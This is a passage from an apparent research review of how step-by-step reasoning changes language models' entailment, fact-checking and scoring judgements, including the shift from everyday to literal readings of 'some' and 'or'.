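On the newest summaries, the direct prompt had a balanced accuracy of 56.3% for CNN and Daily Mail articles and 62.7% for the BBC articles of XSum, while the step-by-step prompt scored 52.5% and 55.9%. Guessing would score 50%. Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2024) reprint these scores in *FIZZ* beside those of their own detector, with averages of 59.5% for the direct prompt and 54.2% for the step-by-step one. The 95% confidence intervals for the two prompts overlap on CNN and Daily Mail but not on XSum, so the loss on XSum is hard to attribute to chance.

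The two tests used different collections of summaries. Tang and colleagues dropped CoGenSumm, the dataset on which Luo and colleagues found their largest gain, because its creators had meant it for ranking pairs of summaries. They relabelled part of Polytope so a summary no longer counted as inconsistent just for omitting or repeating something. They also added four datasets and corrected about a hundred summaries that had conflicting labels in different sources.

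Most detectors give each summary a score, and the experimenter chooses the threshold above which a summary counts as consistent. For the results above, Tang and colleagues also changed how they set thresholds, using a single one for each detector instead of a separate one for each dataset. This can't explain ChatGPT's results, because its answers to both prompts are meant to be a yes or a no, which needs no threshold.

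The age of the summaries can't explain the reversal either. Tang and colleagues also scored each dataset separately and averaged the results, which is why the figures for the newest CNN and Daily Mail summaries differ from those above:

| Articles | System that wrote the summaries | Summaries | Direct answer | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail | Oldest | 2,166 | 74.3 | 66.7 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Intermediate | 375 | 64.5 | 60.4 |
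| CNN/Daily Mail | Newest | 559 | 66.2 | 49.7 |
| XSum | Oldest | 430 | 60.1 | 50.1 |
| XSum | Intermediate | 423 | 69.2 | 60.9 |
| XSum | Newest | 558 | 62.6 | 56.0 |

The step-by-step prompt did worse in all six groups, including the old summaries that make up most of Luo and colleagues' data. The 16.5-point fall on the newest CNN and Daily Mail summaries is the least reliable of these results because it depends heavily on 200 SummEval summaries, on which the score dropped from 78.3% to 40.1%. Fewer than one in ten SummEval summaries are inconsistent, so half of that score may depend on twenty verdicts or fewer.

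FactCC allows the closest comparison, because both groups used the same 503 test summaries and the same prompt wording. The step-by-step prompt raised ChatGPT's score from 74.7% to 79.5% in Luo and colleagues' experiment but lowered it from 79.3% to 69.7% in Tang and colleagues' experiment. Something else must have differed, perhaps the version of ChatGPT, which OpenAI updated during 2023, or the way the experimenters turned ChatGPT's replies into verdicts.

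Tang and colleagues sorted inconsistent summaries into ten groups, according to whether the summariser had distorted something in the article or invented it, and which part of the sentence was wrong. With the step-by-step prompt, ChatGPT caught more of the inconsistent summaries in four groups, the same share in three, and fewer in the other three, by at most about two points. If it caught about as many errors and its balanced accuracy still fell, it must have rejected more consistent summaries.

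Across the CNN and Daily Mail groups, ChatGPT caught about 57% of the inconsistent summaries with either prompt. Most of these came from the oldest systems, for which balanced accuracy was 74.3% with the direct prompt and 66.7% with the step-by-step one. If the 57% rate also holds for those systems, then by a rough calculation ChatGPT accepted about 92% of their good summaries when it answered directly (2 × 74.3 − 57), but only about 76% when it reasoned first. Luo and colleagues, by contrast, found that it accepted more than 95% of the good summaries in such datasets after reasoning.

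ChatGPT may have applied a stricter standard in the later experiment. But a program that counts any reply without a clear "yes" as a "no" would produce the same pattern, because a long reply is more likely to hedge or to put the verdict where the program doesn't check for it. Tang and colleagues note that ChatGPT's performance varied substantially with the wording of the prompt. The two experiments found opposite effects on the same 503 summaries, so neither is good evidence for how step-by-step prompts affect summary checking in general.

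Yang and colleagues' own detector, FIZZ, shows that breaking the task into parts can still help. It uses a language model to split a summary into short statements, each containing one piece of information. A separate NLI model scores each statement against the article, and the lowest score is used for the whole summary. FIZZ averaged 71.0% on the newest summaries, against 64.7% for a version that didn't split the summary. A program makes FIZZ check every statement, whereas a model that is only asked to reason step by step can skip some. The result therefore supports the idea behind the first view, but it isn't evidence that chain-of-thought prompting helps.

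### Explanations in the worked examples

Ye and Durrett published an early warning against expecting too much from explanations. They tested four models on 250 pairs from e-SNLI, comparing the explain-then-predict and predict-then-explain prompts described earlier with one whose examples had no explanations. Because the choice of examples can change the result, they repeated the test with five sets of examples for InstructGPT and three for each of the other models. This table gives the average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation across sets in brackets:

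| Model | No explanation | Explanation first | Verdict first |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 44.0 (3.8) | 39.3 (7.8) | 43.4 (1.6) |
| GPT-3 | 43.3 (5.7) | 40.4 (4.5) | 48.7 (2.4) |
| InstructGPT | 56.8 (2.0) | 41.8 (2.5) | 59.4 (1.0) |
| text-davinci-002 | 69.1 (2.0) | 75.6 (7.6) | 69.4 (5.0) |

(One sentence in the paper attributes InstructGPT's 56.8 and 59.4 to a question-answering dataset, but its table of results places them under e-SNLI.)

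InstructGPT's accuracy fell 15 points when it explained first, far more than it varied between sets of examples. When it gave the verdict first, it did slightly better than without explanations. Both prompts with explanations contained the same kind of human-written examples, so their presence can't have caused the loss. InstructGPT probably lost accuracy because it had to write its own explanation first and then chose a verdict to fit it.

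The most accurate of the four models, text-davinci-002, gained 6.5 points on e-SNLI from explaining first. But its results varied by more than that between sets of examples, and three sets are too few to establish the gain. OPT and GPT-3 did slightly worse when they explained first, but these losses were also smaller than the variation between sets. InstructGPT's loss is the only clear effect among the four models. PaLM-540B, which was more accurate than any of them, also lost about five points on e-SNLI when it wrote out a single chain of reasoning.

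Explanations helped more in Ye and Durrett's two question-answering tasks. In one, a model reads invented statements such as "Mary hangs out with Danielle" and "Danielle is a student", then answers a question such as who hangs out with a student. It has to find one fact and use it to look up another. Explaining first raised text-davinci-002's accuracy on this task from 72.0% to 86.9% and InstructGPT's from 54.8% to 58.5%, but lowered OPT's from 40.5% to 29.6%.

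Ye and Durrett contrast their tasks, which depend on what a text says, with the "program-like" tasks on which earlier researchers had reported large gains, such as adding integers and predicting what a computer program does. Sprague and colleagues, whose paper Durrett also co-wrote, later drew a similar distinction. But text-davinci-002's large gain on the invented statements shows that a task doesn't need numbers to benefit from chain-of-thought prompting. A model already has something to keep track of when it follows a chain from Mary to Danielle to "student". SNLI captions rarely have such chains, whereas long documents often do, so a loss on SNLI is poor evidence of how the prompting will affect accuracy on a contract or a news article.

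### Reading judgements in later models

People do worse at some tasks when they deliberate. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (2025), Liu, Geng and colleagues tested language models on six such tasks. Step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy substantially on three of them and had mixed effects on the rest. In the largest gap, OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons before it answers, scored 36.3 points below GPT-4o, though the two models also differ in other ways.

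Sentiment classification is closer to everyday entailment, since both usually depend on a quick reading of a short text. *Task Complexity Matters*, a 2026 study of sentiment analysis, compared models with and without reasoning. Reasoning lowered the average F1 from 91.5 to 86.7 on film reviews and from 74.9 to 71.3 on Amazon reviews, but raised it from 36.6 to 38.6 on GoEmotions, where the model has to identify particular emotions. Naming an emotion involves no more formal logic than rating a film review, so symbolic operations can't fully explain when reasoning helps. Perhaps it also helps when there are many similar labels to choose between, and "neutral" and "entailment" can be just as hard to tell apart.

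The strongest models show less sign of harm. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports results for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 on a 77-question official test, with reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning raised GPT-5's accuracy on the logical-reasoning questions from 92% to 98% and Claude's from 88% to 98%. On reading comprehension, both went from 96.3% to 100%, a difference of one question. Reasoning seems to have helped more on the logical-reasoning questions, as the second view predicts, but both models missed only one reading question without it, so they had almost no room to improve there.

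On the 77 questions, reasoning never changed either model's answer from right to wrong. On a larger set of 1,037 questions, reasoning raised overall accuracy by 3.4 points for GPT-5, which removed about half of its errors, and by 2.5 points for Claude. These questions have carefully written answer options and a single official answer, so a model can't lose marks by applying an unusually strict standard of support, as it can when it judges a summary in isolation.

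## The view that reasoning changes which inferences count as valid

On the third view, reasoning before answering shifts a model's judgements from what an ordinary reader would take a sentence to mean towards what the sentence strictly entails. Accuracy then rises if the labels follow formal logic and falls if they follow ordinary readers' interpretations.

### What "some" suggests

Someone who hears "some boys play" will usually conclude that not all of them do. The sentence doesn't entail this, because it would still be true if every boy played. The listener assumes that a speaker who knew all the boys played would have said so. Linguists call such a conclusion an implicature, something a speaker suggests without literally saying it. A speaker can take back an implicature, but not an entailment. "Some boys play. In fact, all of them do" makes sense, but "All boys play. In fact, some of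 them don't" is a contradiction. "Or" works similarly, since an offer of cake or fruit suggests that you can't have both.

Jeretič, Warstadt and colleagues (2020), in *Are Natural Language Inference Models IMPPRESsive?*, built a dataset, IMPPRES, that gives sentence pairs of this kind two labels, one for each reading. Applied to the boys, their scheme works like this:

| Premise | Hypothesis | Literal label | Everyday label |
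|---|---|---|---|
| Some boys play | Not all boys play | Neutral | Entailment |
| Some boys play | All boys play | Neutral | Contradiction |
| All boys play | Some boys play | Entailment | Contradiction |
| All boys play | No boys play | Contradiction | Contradiction |

The scheme has twelve kinds of pair. Six have different labels under the two readings, and the other six are contradictions under both. A model that always read "some" literally and made no mistakes would therefore score 100% against the literal labels and 50% against the everyday labels.

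A model may also apply neither standard consistently. Jeretič and colleagues tested BERT, a 2018 language model, after training it on MultiNLI, a large NLI dataset. On the "some" and "all" pairs where the two standards give different labels, 55% of its answers matched the everyday label and 36% matched the literal one. These proportions depended on details such as which sentence came first.

### The same model with more or less thinking

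Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entertain, then Cancel*, tested the third view most directly. They varied only how much each model reasoned, by changing its thinking setting. In a typical item, a speaker says "Some teenagers criticize Guy", and they asked the model whether it would conclude that the speaker believes "Not all teenagers criticize Guy". Answering "yes" follows the everyday reading of "some", and answering "no" follows the literal one.

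Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, gave the everyday reading of "some" 28.2 percentage points less often with thinking on than with it off, and that of "or" 36.4 points less often. These figures come from only about 30 items per word, and the 95% confidence interval for "some" runs from 16.7 to 41.0 points. On a larger set of 300 items per word, the drop was 37.7 points for both words. The everyday reading of "some" fell from 38.8% of answers to about 1%, so the model already favoured the literal reading with thinking off.

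Kou and colleagues found a significant shift on "some", "or" or both in 30 of 40 open models. Four moved the other way, five showed no significant change, and one shifted only in the yes-or-no format. They didn't correct this count for the number of tests, but chance would produce only about two such shifts. The 40 models aren't independent, since nearly half are Qwen models or were built from them. Among closed models, GPT-5 gave the everyday reading of "some" 20.6 points less often at high reasoning effort than at minimal effort, and the everyday reading of "or" 18.8 points less often.

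Thinking does not make models literal about every logical word. Results for "can" and "have to" were mixed, and Qwen3-14B barely changed when the researchers pooled these with "some" and "or". A preregistered test on the pooled items failed.

Some of the measured shift in Qwen3-8B also occurs because thinking makes the model more likely to answer "no". When Kou and colleagues reworded the question so that "no" was the everyday answer, thinking made that answer 22.7 points more common. They therefore also used what is essentially the NLI task, asking whether, if the first sentence is true, the second must be true, may be true or false, or must be false. Thinking still made the everyday reading less common in Qwen3-8B, by 34.0 points for "some" and 13.8 for "or". Of 24 models, 21 shifted towards the literal reading on at least one of the two words.

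DeepSeek-V4 is an exception. Thinking raised the rate at which it gave "some" its everyday reading by 8.9 points in the Pro version and 16.9 in the smaller Flash version, though Kou and colleagues tested both versions only with yes-or-no questions. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, thinking raised that rate by 21.2 points with yes-or-no questions but lowered it by 5.1 points in the three-way choice. Much of Sonnet's rise was a shift towards answering "yes", which also appeared when the researchers removed the speaker's sentence.

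These are mostly comparisons of built-in thinking. Kou and colleagues also gave two models a step-by-step prompt with thinking switched off. This table shows how often each model gave the everyday reading, in per cent:

| Model | Word | No reasoning | Step-by-step prompt | Built-in thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | some | 29.5 | 10.3 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | or | 37.4 | 6.1 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | some | 65.4 | 46.2 | 15.4 |
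| Qwen3-32B | or | 55.6 | 45.5 | 8.1 |

The prompt shifted both models in the same direction as built-in thinking, but by a smaller amount. Its effect on Qwen3-32B is uncertain because the results with the prompt varied by 10 to 14 points between runs. Chain-of-thought prompting can evidently change how a model reads "some", but results from reasoning models probably overstate the size of the change.

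Thinking helped with implicatures that depend on the conversation. For example, "I wore gloves" means no when it answers "Did you leave fingerprints?", but the word "gloves" doesn't normally carry that meaning. With thinking, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose by 17.5 points on indirect answers to yes-or-no questions and by 10.7 points on figurative language. None of the 14 models that Kou and colleagues tested on the indirect answers did significantly worse with thinking.

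A possible explanation is that the literal meaning of "I wore gloves" doesn't answer the question, so a model that reasons longer has to infer what the speaker meant. "Some boys play" has a usable literal meaning, and a model that checks whether "not all" strictly follows will find that it doesn't. When Kou and colleagues forced models to answer partway through their reasoning, many gave the everyday reading early and dropped it later, which fits this account.

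More thinking seems to bring people closer to the everyday reading of "some", whereas it takes most of these models further from it. Kou and colleagues cite experiments in which adults who rejected "Some elephants are mammals" as a poor description took longer than those who accepted it, and in which fewer adults rejected it under time pressure. Other psychologists dispute that the everyday reading takes extra effort, and the contrast with the models depends on that claim.

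### A comparison with human listeners

Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, had already found signs of the same shift, using 46 remarks containing "some" from recorded telephone conversations. In one, a speaker says of some places that "they really nail them for tax", and the model must judge whether it is true that some, but not all, places do so. With thinking, the share of such interpretations accepted fell from 100% to 80% for Qwen3-8B, from 89% to 59% for Qwen3-14B, from 80% to 67% for GPT-5.2, and from 89% to 83% for GPT-5.4, a difference of only three remarks. Qwen3-4B accepted every interpretation with or without thinking.

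People rated how likely each interpretation was, and an interpretation counted as recognised if its average rating was higher than the raters' own average across all their items. The human score of 100% on these remarks therefore shows that people generally found "not all" likely, though some individuals may have doubted it.

A high score without thinking doesn't prove that a model understood the speaker. When Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues removed the remark and left only the interpretation, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B still accepted all 46 interpretations. Perhaps these models have learned that "some, but not all" is usually safe to accept. If so, part of the drop in score with thinking could come from closer attention to the remark.

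Results for implicatures that the speaker takes back support this. After the remark about tax, the speaker might add "I think they all do that now", which should make a listener doubt that only some places do. Qwen3-14B lowered its confidence in the original interpretation for 67% of the remarks without thinking and 98% with it. Thinking also raised this percentage for Qwen3-8B, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. With thinking, a model may draw the everyday inference less often and still be better at detecting when a speaker has withdrawn it.

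### Where formal logic and everyday judgement part

"Some" and "or" are only two of the words on which formal logic and ordinary readers disagree. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, tested ten patterns of inference with 20 examples each. They gave each of the 200 items one label for whether it is valid in standard formal logic and another for whether people accept it in everyday reasoning. Three of the patterns show how the standards can diverge:

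- **Vacuous truth.** The premise is that 2 + 2 is not 5, and the conclusion is that if it is 5, there is a blue car outside. Classical logic treats "if A, then B" as true whenever A is false, so the inference is valid. Most people reject it because the car has nothing to do with the sum.
- **Ross's paradox.** The premise is that you must tell the truth, and the conclusion is that you must tell the truth or lie. In standard logics of obligation, you are obliged to do whatever happens in every acceptable course of events. If you tell the truth in all of them, then in all of them you tell the truth or lie. To an ordinary reader, the conclusion sounds like permission to lie.
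- **Free choice.** "You may have cake or fruit. Therefore, you may have cake." Everyday readers accept this at once. In the same logics it is invalid, because the premise requires only that at least one of the two be allowed, and that might be the fruit.

The researchers asked models whether statement B "follows from" statement A, with the possible answers "yes", "no" and "undetermined". They compared four reasoning models with three ordinary ones, which they tested with and without a step-by-step prompt. The table shows how often the answers matched the everyday label for seven of the ten patterns, in per cent:

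| Inference | Valid in formal logic | Accepted in everyday reasoning | Ordinary models, direct answer | Ordinary models, step by step | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If it rains, the ground is wet. It is raining, so the ground is wet | Yes | Yes | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| It is raining, so it is raining and cold | No | No | 56.7 | 88.3 | 100.0 |
| Vacuous truth | Yes | No | 30.0 | 40.0 | 1.3 |
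| Ross's paradox | Yes | No | 3.3 | 50.0 | 12.5 |
| Free choice | No | Yes | 95.0 | 80.0 | 36.3 |
| You may take the train, so you may also not take it | No | Yes | 53.3 | 38.3 | 16.3 |
| It might be raining, so it might not be | No | Yes | 61.7 | 41.7 | 2.5 |

The reasoning models always matched the everyday label when it agreed with formal logic, but seldom when the two conflicted. They could clearly carry out the inferences, and their answers in the conflicting cases mostly followed formal logic. For instance, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking had to judge whether "The Eiffel Tower is not in London" implies "If the Eiffel Tower is in London, Socrates was born in Greece". It rewrote the conditional in logical symbols, correctly worked out that a false first half makes it true, and answered "yes". If the labels come from ordinary readers, this answer is wrong even though the steps were valid.

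The step-by-step prompt made the ordinary models answer "yes" less often on all four patterns that only everyday readers accept, which moved them closer to formal logic. But it also made them answer "no" more often to vacuous truth and Ross's paradox, which are valid in formal logic. They also rejected more of the inferences that are bad by either standard. So the prompt seems to have made these models more reluctant to accept inferences of any kind, whereas the reasoning models leaned specifically towards formal logic.

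That reluctance would also explain why ChatGPT apparently rejected more good summaries after reasoning in Tang and colleagues' test. But the evidence for it is thin, because it comes from three models with 20 examples per pattern, and the models differed widely on several patterns. One of the three, Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct, often answered "undetermined", especially without the prompt, so some of the extra "no" answers may have replaced "undetermined" rather than "yes". Ozeki and colleagues' comparison of reasoning models with ordinary ones also isolates the effect of reasoning less well than Kou and colleagues' test, because the models differ in training as well as in how much they reason.

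### Telling the model which standard to use

If reasoning mainly changes the standard a model applies, an instruction should be able to change it back. Ozeki and colleagues tried this by adding either "Answer using strict formal logic" or "Answer based on everyday intuitive interpretation" to the prompt, each with a sentence of explanation. They measured the result on the 120 items where the two labels differ:

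$$\text{formalist bias} = \text{share of answers matching the formal label} - \text{share matching the everyday label}$$

A score of 1 means that a model always followed formal logic and −1 that it always followed everyday judgement. The ordinary models in this table had the step-by-step prompt throughout:

| Model | Type | No instruction | Everyday instruction | Formal instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
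| gpt-oss-20b | Reasoning | 0.62 | −0.04 | 0.99 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Reasoning | 0.75 | −0.01 | 0.97 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Think | Reasoning | 0.36 | −0.50 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | Reasoning | 0.45 | −0.52 | 0.99 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct | Ordinary | −0.12 | −0.37 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | Ordinary | −0.27 | −0.65 | 0.95 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Ordinary | −0.41 | −0.51 | −0.13 |

The formal instruction worked almost perfectly on most models. Under the everyday instruction, OpenAI's two gpt-oss models were evenly split between the two standards, and no model scored below −0.65. Ozeki and colleagues conclude that models are much easier to move towards formal logic than towards everyday judgement.

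That is true of where the models ended up, but the reasoning models moved further with the everyday instruction. gpt-oss-20b's score fell by 0.66 with that instruction and rose by only 0.37 with the formal one, because it started close to the formal end. This supports the third view. A single added instruction changed a large share of the verdicts, so many of the original answers must have reflected a choice of standard rather than an inability to see the everyday inference.

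The models' failure to get closer to −1 is harder to interpret. Ozeki and colleagues took their everyday labels from the literature in logic, philosophy and linguistics, and they say it remains an open question how well individual items match people's judgements. Many people might not conclude from "You may take the train" that you are also allowed not to take it. If so, a model that answered exactly as people do would also fail to reach −1.

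Another instruction told the model to decide whether logic and everyday reasoning diverge in the case at hand and then use the more appropriate one. The results were unpredictable, as gpt-oss-20b still followed formal logic in most cases (a score of 0.60), while Olmo 3.1 32B Think switched to everyday judgement (−0.48).

### Whether the literal answer is an error

Suppose a colleague says that some of the tests failed, and an assistant leaves open whether all of them did. Kou and colleagues consider this kind of answer technically correct but likely to miss what the speaker meant. They also point out that the sentence permits both readings, so a benchmark that accepts only one answer can't show whether a model has changed its interpretation or become less competent.

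The case for calling it an error starts from how most NLI datasets get their labels. Under an early definition quoted by Jeretič and colleagues, a premise entails a hypothesis if a person reading the premise would typically infer that the hypothesis is "most likely true". Linguists argued over whether this should count as entailment, but later datasets used something close to it, partly because it let untrained people do the labelling. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017), which introduced MultiNLI, used the same kind of majority vote as SNLI. If most annotators take "some" to mean "not all", a model that answers "neutral" is wrong by the dataset's definition.

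A majority of annotators can settle a label without showing that the inference is safe. Whether "some" implies "not all" depends on what the speaker knows. An early news report may say "some passengers were injured" only because the reporter hasn't yet heard about the rest. Kou and colleagues wrote scenarios to test this and had a panel of annotators with PhD-level training judge 24 of them. The panel found "some" misleading whenever the speaker had checked every case and acceptable whenever the speaker hadn't. Always reading "some" as "not all" would therefore be a mistake even by everyday standards.

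Most of the models made little use of what the speaker knew. With thinking on, Qwen3-32B's readings differed by only 4.2 points between speakers with full and partial knowledge. For gpt-oss-120b, the difference was 84.0 points at low reasoning effort but only 62.5 at high effort. By an everyday standard, that drop is a loss, because good listeners take into account what the speaker knows.

Labels based on formal semantics avoid the problem of guessing what readers would infer. In Arkoudas and Batzoglou's proof tests, for example, a program checks each step, so only the formal reading counts as correct. But the labels still depend on which formal system is chosen. Classical logic accepts vacuously true inferences, whereas relevance logic, which requires a connection between premise and conclusion, was designed partly to exclude them. Philosophers and linguists have proposed several formal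 accounts of free choice and haven't agreed on one. A reasoning model that answers "yes" to the inference about the blue car is following the textbook system, one of several.

The best standard depends on the use. Someone checking whether a contract guarantees a right should want the literal reading, since the other side can always deny an implicature. Someone checking a news summary should also care about what it suggests. If the article says all the passengers were injured and the summary says some were, the summary is literally supported but misleading. A strict model would accept it even though an everyday reader would object, so a stricter standard doesn't always mean more rejections.

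This probably matters little for scores on ordinary datasets, at least for "some" and "or" alone. Jeretič and colleagues had three experts examine 200 random MultiNLI pairs, and only three pairs involved an implicature according to at least two of the experts. *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (2026) studied pairs on which the original annotators had split three to two, using a later collection of 100 labels per pair. Features such as negation and words like "every", "most" and "only" explained just a few per cent of the variation between pairs in how much annotators disagreed.

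A wider change in strictness could matter more. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) sorted annotators' reasons for their NLI labels into eight categories, and about one in six reasons in its sample was "pragmatic", meaning it drew on what the sentence suggests beyond its literal content. A model that stopped accepting such reasons could lose many points on labels of this kind. Neither Kou and colleagues nor Ozeki and colleagues tested news summaries, so the size of the effect there is unknown. A change in strictness also can't by itself explain ChatGPT's opposite results on the FactCC summaries, because it doesn't explain why strictness changed differently in the two experiments.

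Anyone who compares prompts should therefore state the standard in both. A question such as "Does B follow from A?" doesn't specify one. The prompt should specify whether the hypothesis must be true whenever the premise is, or only be something a typical reader would conclude. It should also specify whether implicatures count, whether the model may use background knowledge, whether to assume that the writer knew all the relevant facts, and what to answer when the text is inconclusive. The people who label the test items need the same instructions, or the score will still mix two standards.

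Even then, the model may not comply. Kou and colleagues added an instruction suited to the type of question, but on a held-out set of "some" and "or" items it raised Qwen3-8B's everyday readings from 1.2% to only 3.5%. A simple precaution is to include a few pairs such as "some boys play" and "not all boys play" in the test and see which reading the model gives with each prompt. The pairs should cover more than one word because, as *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, listeners draw this kind of inference more readily from certain words than from others, and a test based only on "some" and "all" may overstate a model's ability to draw it.

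## How training and answer format affect the comparison

Experiments that compare a model's judgements with and without reasoning often vary other things too, though all three views attribute the change in score to the reasoning. The model may have been trained more on one kind of reply, or the program that reads the replies may find the verdict more easily in one kind. Such differences can change a score by 20 points or more, which is larger than most of the gains and losses described so far.

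### Training on written rationales

The fact-checker ThinknCheck shows one of the largest gains from reasoning on any entailment task. Rao and colleagues built it from Gemma 3 1B and tested it on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that pools claims from nine fact-checking datasets. The scores are balanced accuracy on 29,300 test claims, in per cent:

| Training of Gemma 3 1B | Reply | Score |
|---|---|---|
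| None for this task | Verdict only | 55.7 |
| None for this task | Step by step | 51.4 |
| On verdicts | Verdict only | 57.5 |
| On short rationales with verdicts | Rationale, then verdict | 78.1 |

Without training, the step-by-step prompt lowered the score by 4.3 points, but both scores were close to the 50% expected from guessing, and Rao and colleagues tried only one such prompt. With training, the version that wrote a rationale scored 20.6 points higher than the version that gave only a verdict.

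The rationales were the 24,100 GPT-4o-mini explanations described earlier, kept because their verdicts matched the official labels. They explain claims from the benchmark's development set, the part meant for tuning models. Rao and colleagues read a random sample of 100 explanations and found the reasoning accurate. But they filtered by verdict alone, so an explanation that reached the right verdict through a bad inference could have been kept.

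The development and test claims come from the same nine datasets, so the training also taught ThinknCheck what their annotators count as support. GPT-4o scored 75.9 without such training, and the seven-billion-parameter MiniCheck scored 77.4 after training on synthetic data. ThinknCheck's small lead over them is therefore poor evidence that reasoning helps.

The comparison with the verdict-only version is fairer because both versions were trained on the same claims with the same settings. But the verdict-only version's score of 57.5 is strangely low for a model trained on 24,100 examples from the same datasets. AlignScore, an older fact-checker with about a third as many parameters, scored 70.4 without writing any reasoning. A small model can therefore do much better when it answers directly, and the verdict-only training may have worked badly.

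One possible reason is that most of the training claims were supported. In a separate training run, Rao and colleagues gave "no" examples 3.7 times the weight of "yes" examples to correct for the imbalance. If they weighted each class by the inverse of its frequency, as is standard, about 79% of the claims were supported. A model trained only on verdicts can avoid most errors by learning to answer "yes", but that strategy scores poorly on balanced accuracy. A model trained on rationales can learn far more from each claim, including which passage matters.

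Rao and colleagues sampled each word of the models' answers at random according to its probability, which may also have hurt the verdict-only version. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 60% will then answer "no" four times in ten. After a written rationale, one verdict usually has nearly all the probability, so random sampling does less damage.

A further experiment could train the model on the same rationales but with the verdict placed first, so that the model answers immediately when tested. This would separate the benefit of training on rationales from the benefit of writing one before each verdict. If that version also scored near 78, the benefit would come from the training. This is plausible, since the small verifier that Seo and colleagues trained scored 83.8 both with and without reasoning.

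Rao and colleagues also tried rewarding the model for correct verdicts and the required format, without giving it explanations to copy. Starting from the untrained model, it scored only 52.6, so writing something before the verdict was evidently not enough, at least after 400 training steps. The rationales did not teach the model to reason in general, either. On 2,634 claims made from arithmetic word problems, where guessing would score 50%, the version trained on rationales scored 52.2% and the version trained only on verdicts scored 49.4%. Written steps usually help most with arithmetic, so the 20.6-point gain on LLM-AggreFact probably came more from learning to find support in a text than from better general reasoning.

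The results on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, are harder to interpret. ThinknCheck had a balanced accuracy of 64.7%, MiniCheck 50.0% and the verdict-only version 21.7%. Rao and colleagues take the last figure as confirmation that reasoning helps a model handle new kinds of claims. But a model that knows nothing about science should score about 50%, and reversing every verdict of a yes-or-no judge that scored 21.7% would raise its score to 78.3%.

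A score that low suggests a fault in the test. The program could have swapped the labels, or many replies could have lacked a readable verdict and been counted as wrong. The second explanation would require about 57% of the replies to be unreadable if the readable verdicts were no better than guesses. The same model scored 49.4% on the arithmetic claims, which suggests that its answers there were readable, so the problem would have to be specific to SciFact. Rao and colleagues don't explain the figure, and until someone does, the 43-point gap between the two versions shouldn't count as an effect of reasoning.

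They also sorted ThinknCheck's replies into ten equal groups by rationale length. Accuracy was highest for rationales of medium length. The model accepted too many claims when its rationales were shortest, often because a claim reused the document's words, and rejected too many when its rationales were longest. They conclude that succinct but substantive reasoning is the most reliable for a model of this size.

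That conclusion doesn't follow, because the model chose the length. The model is likely to write a long rationale for a claim that depends on several passages. Such claims are also harder to judge, so they could lower the accuracy of the longest group even if the extra words helped. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that length is not the cause. To measure the effect of length, they would have to make the model write both short and long rationales for the same claims.

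### How to read a judge's score

People also use language models to judge the quality of a text, often by giving it a score. This isn't entailment, but it shows that the way an experimenter reads the answer can determine whether reasoning seems to help. Just before a model writes a score, it assigns a probability to each possible number. The mode is the most probable number, which is what the model normally writes. The mean is the average of all the numbers, weighted by their probabilities. Here is an invented example with two replies to the same question:

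| | Probability of 6 | Probability of 7 | Probability of 8 | Mode | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 10% | 50% | 40% | 7 | 7.3 |
| Reply B | 40% | 50% | 10% | 7 | 6.7 |

The two replies tie when compared by their modal scores, but A is better when compared by mean score. If the judge writes an explanation before giving each score, and both explanations end by calling the reply good but not excellent, it may put 98% of the probability on 7 both times. The slight preference for A then disappears.

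Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found such a narrowing in every case they measured. They used RewardBench and MT-Bench, two collections of paired replies for which people have marked the better one. When GPT-4o scored single replies from RewardBench, the standard deviation of its score distribution was 0.103 without reasoning and 0.039 with it, on a scale from 0 to 1. The following table shows how often two of their judges gave the better reply the higher score, in per cent, with a tie counting as half:

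| Judge | Score read as | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Mode | 85.1 | 84.0 |
| GPT-4o | Mean | 87.4 | 88.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mode | 69.6 | 72.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mean | 72.7 | 79.3 |

Reasoning slightly improves GPT-4o's accuracy if the experimenter reads only the number it writes, and slightly lowers it if the experimenter uses the mean. For Llama 3.1 8B, the loss from reasoning is more than twice as large with the mean as with the written number. Wang and colleagues made 40 comparisons using the mean, across four judges, two ways of scoring and five sets of replies, and scoring without reasoning was more accurate in 30 of them.

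Reasoning usually helped when the judge saw both replies and chose the better one. Wang and colleagues suggest that comparing two texts is harder for small models, so these models gain more from reasoning than they lose from the narrower distribution. The largest difference was on MT-Bench, where Prometheus-2-7B, a model built for judging, scored 75.4% with reasoning and 33.4% without. Guessing would score 50%, so something other than a lack of reasoning probably went wrong with its direct answers.

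For a yes-or-no entailment judgement, the mean is the probability of "yes". It is useful for deciding which of two summaries has better support, or when the experimenter can choose a threshold. Vaddi and Luo and colleagues both read only the written verdict, which discards this information. This loses more information with a direct-answer prompt, because its probabilities are more informative than those that follow a written explanation.

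Wang and colleagues measured each distribution after a single explanation. Averaging over several explanations could restore some of the spread, since different explanations might lead to different scores, but they didn't try this. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) gives reason to doubt that averaging would restore much. Althoubi had two Qwen3 models answer mathematics and exam questions eight times each, with thinking on and off. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, two wrong answers by Qwen3-8B to the same question matched 74.8% of the time with thinking and 60.1% without.

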